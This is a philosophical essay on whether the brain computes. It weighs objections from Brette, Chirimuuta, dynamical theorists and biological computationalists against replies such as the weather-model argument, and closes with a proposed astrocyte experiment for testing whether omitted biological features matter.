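Neural computationalism doesn't require a digital code, but the artificial networks its supporters cite still leave out most of what brain tissue does. The networks' units have no shape, release no chemicals and never grow or die. Computationalists assume that such features don't affect the computation, or affect it only in ways that numbers can represent. Critics reject this assumption for several reasons, each of which needs a separate answer.

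### A brain without a programmer

Romain Brette's *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) attacks the engineering concepts that neuroscientists use, including computation. In his own summary, *The brain, in theory*, Brette complains that mainstream theorists treat biology as mere "implementation", as if it hardly mattered that thinking is something living things do. His argument against calling the brain a computer runs as follows:

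1. A computer is a programmable machine, so a user can change what it does by giving it different instructions.
2. If a neural network has a program, the program is its set of connection strengths, and someone outside the network has to be able to set them.
3. Nobody sets the brain's connection strengths. They change through the brain's own processes.
4. So the brain is not literally a computer.

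The argument depends on a distinction between parameters and variables. Someone who runs a McCulloch-Pitts network sets the connections beforehand and then lets the activity unfold, so the connections are parameters and the activity is a variable. 王 (2026), in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the Brain a Computer?"), a Chinese review of the book, compares this to a lamp whose owner turns a dial, after which the bulb heats up by itself. Brette argues that synaptic strengths in the brain are variables too, so the brain has nothing that corresponds to the dial.

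Brette considers two candidates for the brain's programmer, evolution and learning, and rejects both. The genome specifies proteins and constrains development, but it contains no map of the brain or list of synaptic strengths. Natural selection also has no goal, so Brette thinks that anyone who literally calls it programming has slipped into intelligent design. Learning follows particular biological rules and cannot change the brain in just any way, so a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess.

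Brette's point about evolution doesn't rule out that the brain computes. Nobody engineered the heart, yet natural selection gave it the function of pumping without having a goal, and it could give another organ the function of computing in the same way. Brette has refuted the literal claim that evolution wrote a program, but most people who say this don't mean it literally.

The point about parameters is more serious because it concerns how the models work. One answer is that neural activity and synapses often change at different speeds. People recognise a face in a fraction of a second, while many lasting changes in synapses take minutes or longer, so a network with fixed weights may describe the recognition well. It will do worse where synapses strengthen or weaken for a few tenths of a second after a burst of spikes, as many do. Modellers can also let the weights vary, as in the predictive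 coding equations given earlier, where one rule changes the state and another changes the weights without anyone having to intervene.

王 adds that AI systems are also becoming harder to control directly, since engineers no longer set the weights by hand and cannot fully explain what the strongest systems do. Engineers can still copy or overwrite every weight, which nobody can do with a brain. But this difference in people's access to a system does not settle whether the system computes.

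### The reply from the meaning of "computer"

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that disputes like this one are about the meaning of the word "computer". Many brain scientists and philosophers use it for a human-made machine that carries out stored instructions in sequence, and the brain doesn't work that way. According to Richards and Lillicrap, computer scientists use it for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function, given enough time and memory. They apply it to devices made of DNA, for example. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, so by this definition the brain is literally a computer. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that researchers should stop arguing and say which meaning they intend.

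McCulloch and Pitts showed that formal neurons can implement any logical function when someone chooses the right connections. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), Brette argues that this does not make the brain a computer, because saying what it can compute "in theory" leaves out the need for a programmer. Someone could in theory wire a large pile of electronic components to compute any function, but the pile is not a computer. Brette accepts that an educated person who follows the steps of long multiplication is a computer in a trivial sense. Engineers modelled computers on that one human ability, and he sees no reason to assume that perception and movement work the same way.

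Brette is right about the pile, and Richards and Lillicrap are right that the two sides often mean different things. But neither point counts against the generic thesis that the brain computes, because that thesis doesn't require that anyone can program the brain. The machine that swaps 0s and 1s computes even though it can do nothing else. Brette himself notes that this is why discussions of computationalism usually concern whether the brain computes.

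He then asks what "computes" means. Neuroscientists say the brain computes where a sound comes from. If they mean only that people can tell where it comes from, the word adds nothing. If they mean the brain carries out a series of elementary operations, they have to identify them. And if they mean the brain produces a representation of the location, they have to explain what makes it a representation.

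Piccinini's definition also allows a process to be computation without dividing into steps. For example, a sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right. If certain neurons have the function of turning that difference in timing into a difference in firing, and only the timing and the firing matter to how they do it, then those neurons compute by this definition. This is a stronger claim than that people can locate sounds, and it could be false. Agreeing on definitions makes the question clearer, but answering it still requires studying the neurons.

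### Models that succeed by simplifying

Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), directs her criticism at the models. Her argument, applied to the inference from successful models to a computing brain, is this:

1. The brain is too complex for anyone to model as it is. Its parts vary greatly, they keep changing, and there is order at many scales.
2. Computational models succeed because researchers leave out most of this complexity and design experiments that keep the results simple.
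3. The success of such a model shows that the simplification is useful. It does not show that the structure in the model exists in the brain.
4. So the success of computational models does not show that the brain performs the computations they describe.

In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Chirimuuta rejects what she calls the "literal interpretation" of the models and prefers to treat them as analogies. *Reorienting Realism* (2022), an earlier talk, explains that scientists choose simplifications partly for their accuracy, but also because the mathematics is manageable or because they have a technology in mind. As a historical precedent, she gives the dominant theory of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which held that the whole brain works through arcs from sensation to movement, like the knee jerk. The theory appealed to researchers because it broke a complicated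 system into simple parts, but critics at the time said that it underestimated the brain.

This strengthens the storm objection. If experimenters choose conditions in which simple models work, the models are more likely to succeed even if the brain does not compute, so their success is weaker evidence for computationalism.

In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, the philosopher Mark Sprevak replies that people also simplify when they describe things that certainly compute, such as pocket calculators. Addition is defined for infinitely many pairs of numbers, but an eight-digit calculator can handle only finitely many, so saying that it adds is strictly an idealisation. Similarly, a programmer may write a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 100, and the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chip, may replace the loop with the stored answer, 5,050. Programmers still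 describe the machine by the code they wrote, and nobody concludes from such simplifications that calculators and laptops compute only by analogy.

Chirimuuta accepts that idealisation alone proves nothing, but answers that calculators differ from brains because people built them so that their physical workings would match the arithmetic closely enough. She asks why anyone should think that evolution worked like a computer engineer. Engineers keep a computer's function separate from its material, but in living things the two usually depend on each other. A protein's function, for example, depends on the shape it folds into. Sprevak responds that organisms must solve computational problems to survive, so selection would favour organs that solve them by computing. This argument needs more support, because many animals must also keep warm to survive, and fur helps them do so without computing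 anything.

Sprevak has shown that a simplified model can be literally true of a computing system at the right level of description. But Chirimuuta's objection requires only the weaker claim that a model's success is poor evidence that it is literally true. Sprevak's examples don't count against that claim, because people knew that calculators compute before they built idealised models of them.

Michael Kirchhoff goes further in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*. In one well-known model of early vision, cells apply a filter called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which picks out edges. Kirchhoff accepts that engineers can build machines that compute this filter to any chosen finite precision, but denies that nervous systems compute it, because the function involves mathematical idealisations. For example, the mathematical filter extends infinitely in all directions, unlike any cell's receptive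 field. Sprevak's calculator example answers this version of the objection well, because a calculator also falls short of the exact addition function and yet still adds.

Other critics think that Chirimuuta infers too much from what models leave out. In *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo argues that idealised models can still capture central features of cognition to a good approximation. Carrie Figdor compares them to a tourist map, which omits most of a town but correctly shows where the landmarks are in relation to each other. In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor asks which omitted features matter, and why.

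Chirimuuta argues that units in artificial networks are points with no anatomy, although the structure of a real neuron affects what it does. Learning in the brain also involves many processes besides changes in synaptic strength, and the networks omit the chemistry of neurotransmitters. Figdor agrees that current models are deficient, but she doubts Chirimuuta's much stronger claim that the laws of nature prevent any non-living machine from having the full range of a living thing's cognitive functions. That claim holds only if the omitted features are both essential to cognition and impossible to reproduce in other materials, and listing the omissions doesn't establish either condition.

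Chirimuuta's argument concerns digital computers, and she concedes that the analogy between brains and analog computers may be much closer, because structure and function are more connected in analog machines. According to Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Danielle Williams develops the related reply that cognitive systems could compute in the mechanistic or analog sense, even if the brain does not literally implement the computational descriptions in scientists' models. Someone who accepts this reply can agree with Chirimuuta about the models and still be a computationalist, but will need other evidence that the brain computes.

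### The steam-engine governor

Dynamical theorists offer a different picture of what the brain might be doing. Tim van Gelder introduced the best-known example in a 1995 article. A steam engine speeds up when its load falls, and someone who wants it to run steadily has to keep adjusting the valve that admits the steam. A computer could do this by repeating a few steps:

1. Measure the engine's speed and compare it with the target.
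2. If they differ, calculate how far to move the valve.
3. Move it and start again.

James Watt's governor does the job without any steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle that has two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve a little. The arms obey this equation:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ is its rate of change and θ″ is its acceleration. ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gears, l is the length of the arms, g is the strength of gravity and r is friction. The first term throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third slows them. At a steady speed the angle is constant, so cos θ = g / [l(nω)²]. If the arms are half a metre long, they hang at about 44° when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute and at about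 69° when it makes 70.

While the engine's speed is changing, the governor's arms lag behind it, and the valve they control is already changing the speed again. Van Gelder concluded that the angle of the arms is not a symbol for the speed and that nothing in the governor calculates. He argued that cognition also consists of continuous mutual adjustment between a brain, a body and their surroundings, so it may be more like the governor than like a computer.

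Brette also uses the governor to argue that a system can follow laws without running an algorithm. An algorithm requires a finite set of elementary operations carried out in order, and planets follow laws without carrying out such operations. The same is true of a nerve cell's membrane. A computer solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how the voltage across the membrane changes, in small steps, but the voltage itself changes continuously. Neuroscientists who claim that the brain runs algorithms therefore have to identify the operations it carries out.

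This is a good argument against the view that all cognition is algorithmic. Neural computationalists can reply that computation need not be algorithmic, since analog computers do not work in steps either. The philosopher William Bechtel also disputed van Gelder's reading of the governor. He thinks the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the angle varies with the speed and the valve responds to the speed only through the angle.

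### Whether counting analog processes empties the thesis

If analog processes can be computations, computationalists have to say whether the governor computes. On Piccinini's account, that depends on its function. The whole device, like the float valve described earlier, has to let in one particular substance. But the link between the spindle and the valve only has to vary with the speed in the right way, which either arms or a voltage can do. The link therefore has medium flexibility and looks like a very simple analog computation.

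Many control devices contain links like this. If they all compute a little, the claim that the brain computes becomes easier to defend but less interesting, since almost everyone agrees that brains control bodies. The claim would still have content, because storms and stomachs would not count as computing, and neither would a brain whose signals worked only because of their particular chemistry.

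In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, Maley (2022) bases his standard for what counts as a computer on real analog and digital machines, to keep the claim that the brain is a computer informative. In an analog computer, a physical quantity, such as a voltage, rises and falls with the quantity it represents, such as the height of a simulated rocket, and the machine's operations depend on the physical quantity. Maley thinks the brain is probably an analog computer in this sense. Experimenters could show he is wrong about a circuit by finding that nothing in it varies in this way, or that later stages do not respond to what varies.

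Computationalists can legitimately count analog processes as computation, but doing so makes their thesis less informative. Classical computationalists made a bold claim about how thinking works, and most control devices do not work that way. Once the generic thesis includes analog processes, it explains little about how the brain differs from an elaborate governor. Explaining that difference requires specific hypotheses about which quantities the brain represents and what it does with them.

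### Organisms that find out what matters

In a 2024 article, Johannes Jaeger and colleagues went further than van Gelder and argued that cognition is fundamentally not computational. Their argument begins with relevance. A chess program receives a board, a list of legal moves and a definition of winning. A hungry animal in a forest receives no such specification, and it has to pick out what matters in its surroundings before it can solve a problem.

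1. An algorithm can work only on a well-defined problem.
2. Organisms have to turn ill-defined situations into well-defined problems.
3. No algorithm can fully capture how they do this.
4. So cognition is not, at heart, computation.

Jaeger and colleagues attribute the ability to how living things are organised. An organism continually produces and repairs its own parts, which biologists call autopoiesis, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks.

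The third premise is the hardest to defend. A system that needed an explicit rule to select what was relevant, another rule to select that rule, and so on, would never begin. But a trained network has no such list of rules, because it has learned from many examples to respond to some features of its input and ignore others. Today's AI agents can take a request as vague as "find out why this program is slow" and work out which of several thousand files to read. They make mistakes, but animals also overlook things that matter.

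Jaeger and colleagues could answer that people supply the agent's goals and decide what counts as success, whereas an animal's goals come from its need to stay alive. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain how an animal pursues its goals. Even if hunger begins in the metabolism, the search for food could still involve computation, as the generic thesis allows.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask anyone who thinks autopoiesis matters for consciousness to say which capacities it makes possible and how those capacities affect conscious processing. The same demand applies to cognition. Defenders of Jaeger's view would have to name a task that an animal can do because it maintains itself, and that a system that does not maintain itself cannot do.

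*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which is also about consciousness, places organism-centred theories within a scheme of functional descriptions. Behaviour is the coarsest level, computation is finer, and the organisation of the organism and its relations with its environment are finer still. On this reading, an organism-centred theorist claims that a description of the brain's computations leaves out some of the organisation that matters, and need not claim that living matter is special. Describing the theory in functional terms does not make it computational, because a function can depend on its medium, but the dispute becomes easier to investigate because researchers can ask how fine a description must be to account for a given ability. The exchange between Brunton and Mineault about models of the body raises a similar question.

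### Computation that cannot be separated by scale

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru agree with the critics that the brain is unlike a digital computer, but call their position biological computationalism. They describe the brain's computation as hybrid, because discrete spikes occur within continuous processes such as the flow of ions and changing electric fields. They also say this computation cannot be divided into separate scales.

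Suppose a neuron's voltage is rising by half a millivolt every millisecond toward the threshold at which it fires. Thousands of active neurons nearby create a weak electric field that raises the voltage by another half a millivolt, so the neuron fires one millisecond earlier. If many neurons shift in this way, different spikes coincide and the field changes too. A description of only the spikes or only the field would therefore leave out part of what caused the spikes.

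In a digital computer, by contrast, engineers work hard to stop such influences. A program's next step doesn't depend on small variations in voltage, so programmers can ignore them. Milinkovic and Aru's argument is that the brain offers no such place to cut:

1. One can copy an algorithm onto other hardware only if the details below a certain scale make no difference to it.
2. In the brain, processes at small and large scales continually change each other.
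3. So one cannot extract the brain's algorithm and discard the rest as hardware.
4. A digital machine that runs an abstract version may therefore leave out part of the computation.

The last line shows that this position is a revision of computationalism, since saying that part of a computation is missing assumes that there is a computation. *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2025), which sets out the position, calls ion flows, electric fields and the way a neuron's branches combine their inputs "the computational primitives of the system", meaning its basic operations. It also denies that the argument is "biology or nothing". Klatzmann and Doerig likewise consider the view compatible with a functionalism constrained by biology.

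The size of the revision depends on medium flexibility. If an electric field matters only because of its strength and timing, an engineer could in principle replace it with something else of the same strength and timing, and the process would still be a computation in Piccinini's sense. But the engineer would have to copy many more features than today's networks include. If the field or the ions were irreplaceable, the process would fail Piccinini's test, and "biological computation" would be a new name for a view he would count as rejecting computationalism. Milinkovic and Aru seem to choose the first option, since they deny that biology is required.

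### The reply from weather models

Digital machines may also be unable to track the brain's continuous activity, because they store numbers with limited precision. In a continuous chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones, so a digital computer cannot follow the system's exact course for long. If brains are chaotic, a digital copy will soon behave differently from the original.

Klatzmann and Doerig reply that the weather is chaotic too. Meteorologists' models cannot predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year, but they reproduce how storms form, how large they grow and how fast they move. Chaotic systems stay within a set of typical patterns, called an attractor, and a digital model can go through the same patterns in a different order.

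One example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3001, the gap between them roughly doubles with each step, so the runs are unrelated after about 13 steps. Over many steps, however, both average 0.5 and have a third of their values below 0.25.

The reply does not always hold. Another chaotic rule doubles x and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so a number stored with 50 binary digits becomes exactly 0 after at most 50 steps and stays there. The continuous version almost never settles at 0. Modellers therefore have to check that a digital version preserves the statistics they care about, as meteorologists do by comparing their models with real weather.

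Noise in the brain is also a reason to think that the exact course of its activity matters little for cognition. Neurons are noisy because the channels that let ions through their membranes open and close partly at random. A brain could not rely on differences smaller than this noise, since it would not get the same result twice. A digital copy with errors smaller than the noise should be able to recognise faces and plan routes as well as the original, even if its thoughts at a given moment were different.

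In the symposium that Haueis summarises, Zed Adams and Jake Browning describe a stronger version of the worry, the "too messy" argument that biological processes such as neurochemical modulation are so intertwined that no digital system can emulate them. But weather processes are also intertwined, and computers simulate them, so messiness alone does not show that emulation is impossible. It may mean that an accurate emulation would take an extremely large amount of computation. That would be a practical problem for engineers, though cognition may need little of the biological detail.

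The weather reply is useful to people who want to build minds, but it is not evidence for computationalism. The reply also applies to storms, which do not compute. If it is sound, a digital machine could reproduce the brain's patterns whether or not the brain computes.

### How to test whether an omission matters

Klatzmann and Doerig point out that anyone who claims a biological difference between brains and machines matters has to show both that it affects the phenomenon in question and that nothing non-biological could do the same job. These claims are easier to test for cognition than for consciousness, because researchers can measure how well an animal performs a task.

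Most network models leave out astrocytes, star-shaped cells that lie among the neurons and release chemicals of their own. An experimenter could test whether one of these chemicals helps mice remember where a light appeared. The mice would learn two tasks with the same light and the same movement, but only the first would make them wait five seconds before going to where the light had appeared. The experimenter would then block the chemical during the wait. If accuracy fell from 85% to 60% on the first task and stayed the same on the second, the experimenter could conclude that the chemical matters for memory and rule out that the mice had simply become sleepy or stopped seeing well.

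That would show that the models leave out something important, but not whether the missing thing is part of a computation. To test that, the experimenter would keep the chemical blocked and reproduce its effect by a different physical means, such as pulses of light aimed at neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. The pulses would have to excite the neurons as strongly as the chemical had, and at the same moments. As a control, other mice would get the same pulses at the wrong moments.

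| Result | What it means for models without astrocytes | What it means for medium flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the chemical makes no difference | They lose nothing on this task | No evidence either way |
| Memory fails, and well-timed pulses restore it | They need an added signal, which a number could represent | Evidence for it |
| Memory fails, and only the chemical restores it | They lack something that may be hard to add | Evidence against it, if the pulses were a good enough substitute |

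The condition in the last row is serious because an experimenter whose substitute fails can always suspect that it was too crude. One failure would therefore prove little, but a computationalist would find it much harder to explain away a long series of failures with better and better substitutes.

Researchers have already done roughly this kind of experiment with electricity. Klatzmann and Doerig cite a study in which a blind patient reported simple visual impressions when current passed through electrodes in the visual cortex. The current replaced a signal from the eyes, so the experiment shows only that the cortex can use an artificial input. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues intervened further inside the brain. They disrupted rats' memory by infusing a drug into the hippocampus, then stimulated its output cells with electrical patterns that a mathematical model had derived from the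 activity of the cells that send them signals. The stimulation improved the rats' memory. This result fits the middle row of the table, although the electrodes supplied only the pattern of firing and living cells still did everything else.
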